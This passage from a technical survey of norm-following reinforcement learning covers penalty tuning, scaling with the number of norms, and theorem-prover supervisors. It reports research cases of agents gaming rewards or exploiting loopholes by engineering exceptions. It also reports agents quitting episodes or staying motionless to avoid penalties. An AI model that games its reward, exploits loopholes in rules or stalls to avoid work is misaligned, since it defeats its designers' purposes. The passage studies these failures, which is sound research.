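*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward and imitation learning algorithms, isolates the effect of the reward's sign in a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and end the episode. It should stay as long as possible if each step earns a point, and leave at once if each step loses a point. An algorithm that gives every state a negative score will therefore do well when steps lose points and badly when they earn them, regardless of what it has learned about the task.

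The same thing happens in less artificial tasks. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive failed in every environment and always ran until the time limit. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In the GoToDoor environment, where episodes could also end in other ways, they had shorter episodes than agents whose rewards could take either sign, but succeeded less often. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also warns that heavy penalties can push an agent to end the episode as quickly as possible instead of completing the task.

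A penalty for breaking a norm is less dangerous than a charge on every step, because an agent that breaks no norm loses nothing. It makes quitting attractive only if carrying on with the task is likely to involve violations. Suppose the delivery robot has a trip worth 63.0 points ahead of it, but three steps from now it must pass through a crowd, where it is bound to come closer to someone than a norm allows. With a penalty of p, and the discount factor of 0.95 from before, the trip is worth

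63.0 − 0.95³p = 63.0 − 0.857p

If the robot can end the episode for 0 points by returning to its depot, it will do so once p is above 73.5. If the chance of a violation is only 10%, the limit rises to 735, but a developer might well set a higher penalty than that for injuring a pedestrian. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same problem with a self-driving car. If avoiding collisions takes absolute priority, the car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

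In another Pac-Man experiment, the agent was forbidden to eat ghosts but also had to eat one before its score reached 100. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization found a reasonable compromise. They ate about one ghost per game, missed the deadline in under 4% of games and won 82%. The deep Q-network agents won only 18% of their games, compared with 84% when they had no norms to follow. They missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate about one ghost every eleven games. In roughly half of their games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, so their score in those games must have stayed below 100.

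The averages don't show whether these agents were holding back or whether a ghost caught them early. Also, the researchers had tuned the penalties for the other algorithm. Still, the result points to a weakness in any deadline that depends on the agent's progress, since an agent that makes no progress never incurs the penalty.

One remedy is to penalise quitting too. The merchant loses 50 points when its damage reaches the maximum, and Pac-Man loses 500 when a ghost eats it. Each of these penalties is another number for the developer to choose, and it has to outweigh the violation penalties that the agent would avoid by stopping.

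### Norm avoidance

An agent can also finish its task without incurring a penalty and still defeat the purpose of a norm. It follows the formal rule but exploits a loophole, often by deliberately bringing about an exception. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. Alcaraz, who develops the analysis further in his dissertation, compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. He also describes a version of Pac-Man in which the agent may not eat ghosts, except to protect itself from an orange ghost right next to it. Since eating ghosts earns extra points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

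The merchant's permission to extract wood while carrying none has a similar loophole. The merchant could drop its wood after each extraction and use the permission again at the next tree. It has no reason to do this as long as the game's penalty for unloading away from the market is large enough, but that penalty is unrelated to the norm.

Reward hacking, a better-known problem, occurs when an agent does well on an imperfect measure of success but badly by the standard its designers had in mind. The merchant that stays in the dangerous area to collect compliance rewards is an example, because it earns a high score without doing its job. Alcaraz treats norm avoidance as a separate phenomenon because an agent that avoids norms does achieve its goal, though not in the way people expected. The two can occur separately or together. But if the designers' standard includes the purposes of the norms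 as well as the task, norm avoidance is a kind of reward hacking.

Alcaraz's definition concerns steps on which an agent fails to do what a norm requires while an exception defeats that norm. He gives two conditions that can excuse such a step:

- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The exception arose while the agent was pursuing one of its goals in full compliance, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

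As written, the definition counts a step as norm avoidance unless both conditions hold, but Alcaraz's test scenarios make sense only if one condition is enough to rule out avoidance.

A restraining bolt can't draw these distinctions. When a penalty of 20 and a reward of 20 cancel out, the robot receives zero, just as it would at a green light, so the reward doesn't show who caused the exception. Alcaraz's methods therefore learn separate estimates of future violations, future failures to comply, and whether an exception will defeat each norm. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

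### Six test scenarios

Alcaraz tested these methods in six small scenarios built around three norms. A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. An energy management system may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. A tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late.

| Scenario | Policy with the highest reward | Correct behaviour according to Alcaraz |
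|---|---|---|
| 1. Road blocked, no other route | drives on the pavement | drives on the pavement |
| 2. Road blocked, longer route available | drives on the pavement | takes the longer route |
| 3. Energy system could take less in order to buy | takes the optimal amount and buys anyway | takes the optimal amount and doesn't buy |
| 4. As in 3, but it could leave energy for its neighbours | buys without qualifying for the exception | leaves energy for its neighbours, then buys |
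| 5. Tram could wait for more passengers | waits until it is late, then speeds | leaves on time |
| 6. As in 5, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | speeds without being late | waits, keeps to the limit and shortens the next stop |

The policy with the highest reward is right only in the first scenario. Alcaraz compares it with three methods that rank several aims, so that a lower aim matters only when the higher ones leave a choice. The simplest, called Lex, first minimises violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself has defeated, and then maximises reward. Lex is right in four scenarios. In scenario 2 it drives on the pavement, because the agent didn't cause the obstacle. In scenario 4 it leaves energy for its neighbours but doesn't buy any afterwards.

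The second method, Lex-C, adds two aims ranked just above the reward. The agent should first reach as many goals as possible, and then comply with norms even when an exception applies. This makes the car take the longer route, and the method is right in five of the six scenarios. The third, Lex-O, also excuses an agent for causing an exception if it did so on a compliant route to another goal. It is right in all six, because it lets the energy system buy electricity after helping its neighbours. Alcaraz acknowledges that people may disagree about this last case, and says that anyone who thinks the system shouldn't buy can use Lex-C.

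These results don't show how often penalties lead to norm avoidance, because the policy with the highest reward ignores norms. In scenarios 3, 4 and 6 it breaks them, which a large enough penalty would prevent. The same penalty would have no effect in scenarios 2 and 5, where the agent never technically breaks a norm. In scenario 3 it might cause norm avoidance, since the system could take slightly less energy from the pool and then buy legally. The scenarios are also tiny and involve no chance, and Alcaraz chose the correct answers to fit his own definition.

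These methods only add to the developer's work. Every norm needs one test for compliance and another for whether an exception defeats it, so the developer can't save effort by building the exceptions into the violation condition. For Lex-C and Lex-O, the developer must also specify which states count as reaching a goal. None of the three methods deals with agents that work together. If two agents each brought about the exception that the other needed, neither would be responsible for defeating its own norm.

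## Why the work grows with the number of norms

The examples so far had two or three norms each. As the number of norms increases, some parts of the developer's work grow in proportion and others grow much faster. How fast the work grows depends mostly on whether the developer can choose each penalty separately or has to choose them all together.

### Growth rates for ten norms

A list of N norms needs N conditions. The tenth condition takes about as long to write as the first, or less time if the labelling function already supplies the facts it uses.

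The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of norms, because any two norms might conflict. N norms form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten norms form 45. A developer can dismiss most pairs quickly, since many norms never apply at the same time, but checking every pair can still miss a conflict among three norms. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel by noon, must not enter the road on red and must not go faster than walking pace. If it is running late, it can keep any two of these norms by breaking the third, but it can't keep all three. Ten norms form 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more.

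The work of setting penalties grows fastest if the developer tries every combination. With k candidate values for each of N norms, a full grid takes k^N training runs. The number of combined automaton states also multiplies, since each automaton can be in any of its states regardless of the others' states.

| Norms | Conditions | Pairs | Training runs, seven values per penalty | Factor in states, three per automaton |
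|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 343 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16,807 | 243 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 282,475,249 | 59,049 |

Neufeld and colleagues needed about five hours on one processor core to train a Pac-Man agent for 20 million steps. At that rate, the grid for ten norms would take about 161,000 years of processor time.

The last column affects the training program more than the developer, and it overstates the problem. In the normative restraining bolt, an automaton resets as soon as it detects a violation, so it never begins a step in its "violation" state. This means a simple prohibition such as the red-light norm adds no states. A norm with a deadline doubles the number of states because the duty is either pending or not, so ten such norms multiply the number by 1,024.

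Even that factor matters mainly for agents that store a separate estimate for every state. A neural network can take the state of each automaton as a separate input, so ten automata with three states each add 30 inputs. The network still has to learn what to do when several duties are pending at once, and it encounters each combination less often.

Finally, norms change, and so do the tasks and places to which they apply. Any change to the norm base means training the agent again, and the developer may also have to reset the other penalties. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives several reasons why penalties are hard to reuse. A penalty has meaning only relative to the task reward and the other penalties, its effect on behaviour is often nonlinear, and a value that works for one task may fail for another. The developer may have to revise the conditions too. *Constraints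 as Rewards* (2025), a study of robot training, notes that when a reward is a weighted sum of several functions, both the weights and the functions need tuning.

### A grid search with one, two and three requirements

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) ran such a grid search for one, two and three requirements in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train characters for video games. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena. It earned 1 point for arriving and small rewards for getting closer.

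The agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. At every step, it received a fixed penalty for each of these it was failing to do. The researchers tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. They trained one agent for 3 million steps on each combination and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes.

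| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many (all seven met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs of penalties were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Most of the other 47 agents either failed a requirement or did badly at the task. Roy and colleagues conclude that setting penalties by hand "clearly does not scale".

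An agent can meet all three requirements together. The same researchers used a different method, which sets limits on violations, to train an agent that met all three and two more while still reaching the goal. But they trained that agent for 10 million steps, over three times as long as the agents in the grid search, so some of the 343 failures might have been due to too little training.

The searches also differed in more than the number of requirements. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, whereas lava can lie directly in the way. The drop from seven successes in meeting the requirement to two good agents out of 49 may have occurred partly because the lava penalty is hard to set even on its own. A grid search with lava as the only requirement would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't report one.

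The success rate can fall even if the penalties don't interact. If exactly one of seven values worked for each norm, whatever the other penalties were, one run in 49 would succeed with two norms and one in 343 with three. The success rate would fall just as fast, but the developer could find the right values one norm at a time.

This is also a single experiment, with one environment and one learning algorithm. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes it as a chapter. Other evidence on how hard penalties are to tune comes from different tasks and different kinds of search.

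### Searching without a grid

Few developers would run a full grid. With a single penalty, they can find one value that is too low and one that is too high, then keep halving the interval. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a penalty that would train a neural network to use only half of its connections. The search took seven training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. If ten norms each took seven runs and didn't affect one another, the developer would need 70 runs, compared with 282 million for the grid.

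In practice, norms affect one another to some degree. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned rewards for moving forward and using little torque, but its body touched things it shouldn't, its feet slipped and it didn't trot. The researchers added a penalty for each fault in turn. After every training run, they looked at the result and chose the next value.

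| Round | Latest change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slippage | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no penalties | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | contact penalty raised to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 6 | slippage penalty raised to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | slippage penalty lowered to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 9 | gait penalty raised to 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

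Three penalties took nine rounds, far fewer than 343. But the last penalty made the robot's feet slip slightly more, so a strict developer would have readjusted the slippage penalty. At three rounds per norm, ten norms would take 30 rounds if no penalty disturbed the others. If the developer had to retune every earlier penalty after adding each norm, the total would be 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165 rounds. The work would then grow with the square of the number of norms rather than exponentially.

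Kim and colleagues designed this example to show the advantages of their method, so it may not be typical. They also say that controllers for legged robots often have ten or more reward terms and that tuning them often takes several months.

A program can also choose which values to try. Neufeld and colleagues used a standard optimisation algorithm that picks each new set of penalties based on the results so far. They gave it 100 trials for each Pac-Man norm base, whether the base had one norm or three, with penalties between 50 and 5,000. An earlier method computes the smallest sufficient penalties. In the merchant game, the same kind of search found different penalties from that method, but the merchant learned the same policy with both. A search doesn't need to find one exact combination when many sets of penalties lead to the same behaviour.

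This is the clearest evidence against using k^N to measure the actual work. The search still took a lot of computation, because every trial averaged the results of five trained policies. At five hours per policy, 100 trials take 2,500 hours on one core. The developer also had to write a formula, including a ranking of the norms, to score each trial. Neufeld and colleagues expect that larger norm bases may need modestly more trials, but they haven't yet tested this on more than three norms.

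### One penalty for every norm

Under certain conditions, a developer doesn't have to search for a combination at all, because the same large penalty works for every norm. Suppose that the learning problem has finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is below 1, and that at least one policy never breaks a norm. For any policy π, let T(π) be its expected task return and D(π) the expected number of violations of all norms together, discounted like the rewards. If every violation costs p, the policy's total return is

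T(π) − p·D(π)

At least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it is enough to compare policies of this kind. There are finitely many of them, so those that break norms have a smallest value of D, called d, which is greater than zero. Let T_max be the highest task return of any policy and T_c the highest task return of any policy that breaks no norm.

A policy that breaks norms has a total return of at most T_max − p·d. The best compliant policy has a total return of T_c, since it pays no penalties. The compliant policy therefore wins whenever

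p > (T_max − T_c) / d

If every penalty is above this threshold, the agent learns not to break any norm. The penalties don't affect the choice among compliant policies, so it learns the one that does the task best. The penalties don't have to be equal.

For the delivery robot at a red light, T_max is 77.4 and T_c is 63.0. Crossing breaks the norm immediately, so d is 1 and the threshold is 14.4. If another shortcut saved the same time but broke a norm only once in every hundred trips, d would be 0.01 and the threshold would rise to about 1,435. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the rarest violation that the robot could profit from.

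Adding a norm can raise the threshold, either by ruling out the best compliant route or by introducing a rarer violation. But the formula does not include the number of norms, and a single value still covers all of them.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for deterministic systems in which the agent must never reach a failure state. If failure always happens within a fixed time after it becomes unavoidable, then any penalty above some finite level makes every optimal policy safe. Neufeld and colleagues saw the same pattern when training Pac-Man agents. As they raised the penalty for eating ghosts, violations and scores both fell at first and then levelled off.

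The required penalty can still be very large, especially if violations come long after the actions that cause them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that loses C points on every step after reaching an unsafe state, from which it can never leave. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps and all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps before the losses begin. If it acts safely, it earns at least r_min on every step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions are better if

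C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, C must be above 0.67 if the unsafe state is 10 steps away and above 12 if it is 50 steps away. With γ = 0.8, C must be above about 70,000 for 50 steps. Lowering the discount factor was one way to stop the merchant from stalling for compliance rewards, but it also makes the agent weigh distant penalties far less.

Randomness has a similar effect. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty of

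(R_max − R_min) × D/C

for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Here D is the longest time that the task can be expected to take, and C measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. C is 1 if the environment has no randomness, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and the task can take 20 steps, the penalty is 20 when C is 1 and 400 when C is 0.05. Since C and D are hard to measure, the researchers had the agent estimate a suitable penalty from its own predictions of future reward as it learned.

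A large common penalty also makes mistakes in the norm base more harmful. When an officer and an ambulance both excused the robot for entering on red, the overlapping exceptions earned it 20 points. With a common penalty of 2,000, the robot would gain 2,000 points, many times more than it earns by delivering a parcel.

### When norms conflict

If no policy keeps every norm, D(π) is never zero. A very large common penalty then makes the agent reduce the total number of violations, regardless of which norms it breaks. Suppose the robot can get past an obstacle only by bumping into a pedestrian (one violation) or driving over a flower bed for two steps (two violations). With a common penalty, it bumps into the pedestrian.

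Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, although "breaking a vase" is less unsafe than "hitting a baby". People make such distinctions between norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, which draws on psychological research, reports that people largely agree on how to order expressions of disapproval, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The developer has to express these differences in the relative sizes of the penalties, which means choosing N − 1 ratios for N norms.

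A strict ranking of the norms makes the penalties easier to choose, because each penalty only has to be large enough to outweigh everything below it. But the range of penalties grows quickly as norms are added. If each penalty has to be ten times the next one down, then with ten norms the largest is a billion times the smallest.

A developer who wants a compromise instead of a strict ranking has to tune the penalties together. In the Pac-Man game with both a ban on eating ghosts and a deadline for eating one, for example, Neufeld and colleagues found that raising the penalty for eating ghosts too far could make the agent miss its deadline more often, and that high values of either penalty reduced its score.

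Only norms that conflict need to be balanced against one another, though. Suppose ten norms form five conflicting pairs, and the pairs don't affect one another. Testing seven values for each norm in a pair takes 49 runs, so all five pairs take 245. The work depends on the size of the largest group of norms that have to be balanced together, so two norm bases of the same length can require very different amounts of work.

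### When no policy can avoid all risk

Even norms that never conflict can make a common penalty fail if the agent always has some chance of breaking them. Suppose that on every trip, however carefully it drives, the robot has a 1% chance of breaking each norm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that violations happen at the start of the trip, so their penalties aren't discounted. A careful trip with N norms and a common penalty p is then worth

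63.0 − 0.01 × N × p

If the robot can stay at its depot for 0 points, it will make the trip only if the penalty p is below about 6,300/N. But p must also be above 1,435 to stop the robot from taking the shortcut that adds another 1% chance of a violation.

| Norms | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,435 | 6,303 |
| 2 | 1,435 | 3,151 |
| 4 | 1,435 | 1,576 |
| 5 | 1,435 | 1,261 |

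A common penalty of 1,500 works with four norms, but with five, no common penalty can make the robot both leave the depot and avoid the shortcut. If only one norm has a tempting shortcut, the developer can keep a high penalty for that norm and lower the other four, but must then choose penalties separately again. If all five norms have shortcuts like this one, separate penalties don't help, and the developer has to do something else, such as penalise the robot for staying at the depot.

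A developer may also accept a small amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues use an example to show that penalties are poorly suited to this. The agent can either stay where it is or take a risky action, which the developer allows up to 10% of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risk, and if it is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so the agent might take the risk any proportion of the time.

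Ramirez and colleagues show a related problem in training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. They required the average probability it assigned to one category to be at least 70%. Every penalty they tried either left the average well below 70% or pushed it well above 70% and made the classifier less accurate. The 90% and 99% requirements in the arena experiment are targets of the same kind, which may be another reason so few penalties worked there.

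Sometimes even the smallest penalty that researchers try lowers the agent's return too much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalty multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 in each of several environments, looking for the largest multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. In the CarGoal environment, no value met this rule, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest. A multiplier between 0 and 0.3 might have met it, but they tested none. The result shows that a range of multipliers that works in some environments can contain no suitable value for another, even when there is only one multiplier to choose.

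### When large penalties stop the agent from learning

The derivation of the common penalty concerns the best policy, which an agent in training may never find. At first the delivery robot acts more or less at random. Suppose the penalty for entering on red is 10,000 and half of its early attempts to enter the road happen at a red light. The average penalty per attempt is then 5,000 points. If the robot's neural network hasn't yet learned to distinguish red from green, it will estimate a large loss for entering on either color. The robot will then stop entering the road, so it won't learn that entering on green leads to a delivery. With a penalty of 20, the average would be 10 points, which an occasional delivery worth 100 could make up for.

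Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, although larger penalties do no harm in their proof. They expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. A random action replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, while large ones lengthened training.

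The full grid in the arena experiment also included agents with the same penalty for every requirement. With two requirements, both successful agents had unequal penalties. With three, every agent failed, including the seven with equal penalties, even though a good policy existed. Those seven may have failed to learn that policy, or their penalties may have been wrong for requirements that allow a few violations. Either way, the researchers still had to search for penalties, even though a sufficient common penalty exists in theory.

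One remedy is to start with small penalties and raise them during training. This lets the agent learn the task before the penalties become very large, but the developer then has to choose how quickly to raise them or have the training program set the rate.

### How many norms an agent has to obey

People follow far more than ten norms in daily life. Researchers have tried to collect everyday norms in large databases for training language models. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) contains about 292,000 rules of thumb about what people should do in common situations. NormBank (2023) contains about 155,000 norms, each tied to a particular setting and to the roles of the people in it.

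These figures are a poor guide to how many norms one robot would need. Many entries are variations on the same idea, and most concern situations that a delivery robot will never be in. Some describe behaviour that is merely normal or acceptable, which usually needs no penalty.

A traffic code is closer to what a developer would have to implement. Britain's Highway Code has just over 300 numbered rules. Some are legal requirements and others are advice, and many apply only to certain road users, such as cyclists, horse riders or motorway drivers. Still, 300 norms would form 44,850 pairs, and a grid search with seven values per penalty would need more than 10^253 training runs.

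A single rule may also require several norms. Neufeld's rule about turning right on red, for example, took at least four. If every rule in the Highway Code needed four, there would be 1,200 norms and 719,400 pairs of norms. These figures are only illustrative, since some rules would need fewer norms and others many more.

Most norms apply only in certain places, which reduces the number that an agent has to consider at once. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes early research in which people listed what one ought to do in everyday settings such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Ninety-five percent of the norms they gave were specific to the setting. Agreement on the eight most common norms for a setting ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth, so deciding where to end the list is partly a matter of judgement.

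Suppose an agent works in ten settings with eight norms each. If the developer treats these as one list of 80 norms, there are 3,160 pairs to check for conflicts. If norms from different settings never apply together, there are only 28 pairs to check in each setting, or 280 in total. The developer can also search for each setting's penalties separately, as long as the agent's behaviour in one setting doesn't affect what happens in another. Ten separate grids take 10 × 7⁸ runs, or about 58 million, whereas a single grid would take 7⁸⁰. Even 58 million runs are far too many for a full search, so the developer would still need a common penalty or a more efficient way to search.

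Dividing the norms this way creates some work. The labelling function has to recognise the agent's setting, which can depend on the time of day, the event and the roles of the people present, as well as the place. Settings can also overlap. A delivery robot at a crossing outside a school may have to follow traffic law, pedestrian customs and the school's rules at the same time.

The number of norms matters less once the agent is trained. The restraining bolt detects violations by updating one automaton per norm at each step, so the computation grows only in proportion to N. An agent that plans by comparing many possible courses of action against every norm has a much harder problem. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* warns that this risks a "computational explosion" and suggests limiting agents to narrow domains, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, where the list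 of relevant norms stays manageable.

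## Letting a reasoning program decide which norms apply

A developer can write the norms as a set of rules and have a program derive from them, at every training step, whether the agent has broken any. The developer then doesn't have to build exceptions and priorities into violation conditions in advance or write a separate formula for each norm, but the rules must be complete enough for the program to draw the right conclusions.

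### The normative supervisor

Neufeld and three colleagues introduced such a program, the normative supervisor, in 2021. At each step it takes the facts from the labelling function, combines them with the norm base, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that derives whatever follows from them. As Neufeld explains, the rules are in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which one rule can override another. The delivery robot's rules could look like this:

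| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | always holds | having two wheels over the kerb counts as entering the road |
| Defeasible rule | holds unless another rule blocks it | entering the road at a red light is forbidden |
| Defeater | blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite | an officer waving the robot on blocks the prohibition |
| Superiority relation | decides which of two conflicting rules wins | the duty to make way for an ambulance beats the prohibition |

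If the light is red and the robot has two wheels over the kerb, the prover derives that entering is forbidden and that the robot has entered, so the robot receives a penalty. If an officer is waving, the prover can't derive the prohibition, so there is no penalty.

The developer writes each exception once, without adding a cancelling reward. The program determines only whether the prohibition follows from the rules, so overlapping exceptions, such as an officer and an ambulance, don't add up to a gain as they did with the restraining bolt.

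If two defeasible rules conflict and the developer hasn't said which is superior, however, the prover derives neither obligation. The agent can then break either rule without a penalty, and the developer can't tell from the training scores that a priority is missing.

The supervisor originally filtered the actions of an agent that had already been trained. It removed the forbidden actions, and if every action was forbidden, it allowed those that conflicted with the fewest rules. In 2022, Neufeld instead used the supervisor during training so that the agent could plan ahead. The agent received a fixed penalty whenever the prover concluded that its action was forbidden.

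### Institutions

Such rules can also be written so that other robots can use them. In *Robby is Not a Robber (Anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) group norms into institutions. These norms refer to abstract roles, actions and objects, as in "a buyer must pay for the goods". A separate mapping, called a grounding, specifies which robot is the buyer in a particular setting, which of its behaviours counts as paying, and which objects are goods. The program then automatically generates the rewards for following the norms.

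The same norms can therefore guide learning in different domains. A developer who moves the robot from a shop to a market writes a new grounding and keeps the norms. This saves the most work when many settings share norms, and less when most norms apply in only one setting, as with the boardrooms and jogging paths of the previous section.

### Why the size of the penalty can stop mattering

The supervisor uses one penalty for the whole norm base, and Neufeld proves that its size doesn't affect which policies comply best. The agent keeps one estimate for its task reward and another for its penalties. Let D(π) be the expected discounted number of steps on which policy π breaks a norm. With a penalty of p per such step, the policy's return from penalties alone is

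−p·D(π)

Raising p from 1 to 100 multiplies this return by 100 for every policy, so the policies that do best remain the same.

How the agent combines the penalty and task estimates determines whether the developer still needs to find the right penalty size. Neufeld tested two methods. In the first, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the agent keeps only the actions with the best penalty estimate, then chooses the one with the highest task estimate. The delivery robot would wait at the red light whether the penalty was 0.01 or 1,000. Doubling the reward for a handover wouldn't change this either, although it made the robot ignore a penalty of 20 when the reward and penalty were added together.

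The other method, linear scalarization, is the weighted sum from the civility game, so the agent maximises

T(π) − w·p·D(π)

where T(π) is the task return. Here only the product w·p matters. It has to be above 14.4 for the robot to wait, which takes a weight above 14.4 if the penalty is 1 and above 0.72 if the penalty is 20. The developer is free to choose any penalty, but something still has to find the weight. For this, Neufeld refers to the algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, described earlier.

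Both methods save the developer from setting separate penalties only because they treat all violations the same, as the common penalty in the previous section does. They even penalize the agent no more for breaking three norms in one step than for breaking one.

### Tests in Pac-Man

Neufeld first tested the method in a small version of Pac-Man with 15 squares and one ghost that moved at random. Winning earned 500 points, losing took away 500, and eating the ghost earned 200. The norm base required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under its definitions, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The prover had to derive the ban on eating ghosts from these rules because the norm base didn't include it.

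The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering their actions. Ranking and scalarization led to the same policy, so the table shows them together.

| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
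| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training with norms reduced the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth but didn't come close to eliminating violations. Most of the remaining violations must have been avoidable, since the filter prevented nearly all of them without lowering the score. The filter alone prevented every violation but made the agent much worse at the game, because the agent had learned to rely on moves it could no longer make.

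Neufeld then added one rule, an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. The newly trained agents ate 0.851 ghosts per game, as many as the agent trained without norms. A developer can therefore reverse a norm without changing the rules that produced it, although the agent has to train again.

A larger maze with two ghosts showed the limits of this. It had too many states for the agent to store an estimate for each, so the agent calculated its estimates from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Trained on the score alone, it ate 1.67 ghosts per game. Trained with norms and scalarization, it ate 0.034, slightly fewer than the 0.043 it ate with the filter alone. Neufeld suggests that the agent trained with norms probably learned not to get trapped between two ghosts, where it would have to eat one.

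The ranking method failed in this maze. Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it had no chance of breaking a norm. The method ranks any reduction in expected violations above any gain in score, so it ranked staying still above moving.

The permission to eat blue ghosts also had no effect at first, because the features didn't distinguish blue ghosts from orange ones and the agent went on avoiding both. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones. The rule base was correct both times, but someone had to notice that the features lacked a distinction used in the rules. Neufeld warns that choosing such features by hand could be unworkable in more complex cases.

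### Counting violations

When every violation carries the same penalty, an agent that can't avoid breaking one norm has no incentive to obey the others. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) trained the pacifist merchant with the supervisor. The merchant now had a duty to negotiate when attacked, and unloading its goods counted as negotiating. It fought the bandits instead, because it had already broken the norm against being in danger and would receive the same penalty whether it fought or unloaded, and fighting was more profitable.

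Violation counting fixes this by having the prover report how many obligations the agent has failed to meet. A violation is now anything the prover can show to be obligatory but can't show to be true.

| Action when attacked | Obligations not met | Fixed penalty | Violation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | stay out of danger; negotiate | 1 | 2 |
| Unload | stay out of danger | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses its action in three stages. It keeps the actions with the best long-term penalty estimate, narrows these to the ones with the fewest violations at the current step, and picks the one with the highest task estimate. With this change, the merchant unloaded its goods when attacked and avoided the second dangerous area.

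Neufeld also tested a map where avoiding the second dangerous area would force the merchant through two more later. The merchant entered the second area, because one violation was better than two. A filter that checks only the current step would have steered it onto the route with two violations.

The new definition of a violation also made the rules easier to write. The earlier supervisor penalised an action only if the prover could show that that action was forbidden. Suppose the merchant must negotiate, and both unloading and singing count as negotiating. Either action should be enough, but the older translation made both obligatory. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each obligation forbade the other action. Under the new definition, the merchant negotiates by doing either, so neither action is a violation.

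However, the count breaks ties only at the current step. The long-term estimate still records whether the agent broke any norm on a step, not how many. An agent that can either break three norms in a single step or break one norm in each of two steps will therefore choose the first. Counting also treats all norms as equally important. A program can compute penalties that enforce a strict ranking of the norms, but the developer has to supply the ranking.

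### Arguments between stakeholders

The supervisor's design assumes that everyone agrees on the rules, but a taxi company and the police might disagree about when a taxi may stop on the road. Alcaraz proposes a system, π-NoCCHIO, that represents each stakeholder with an avatar, a model containing that stakeholder's arguments about when each norm applies.

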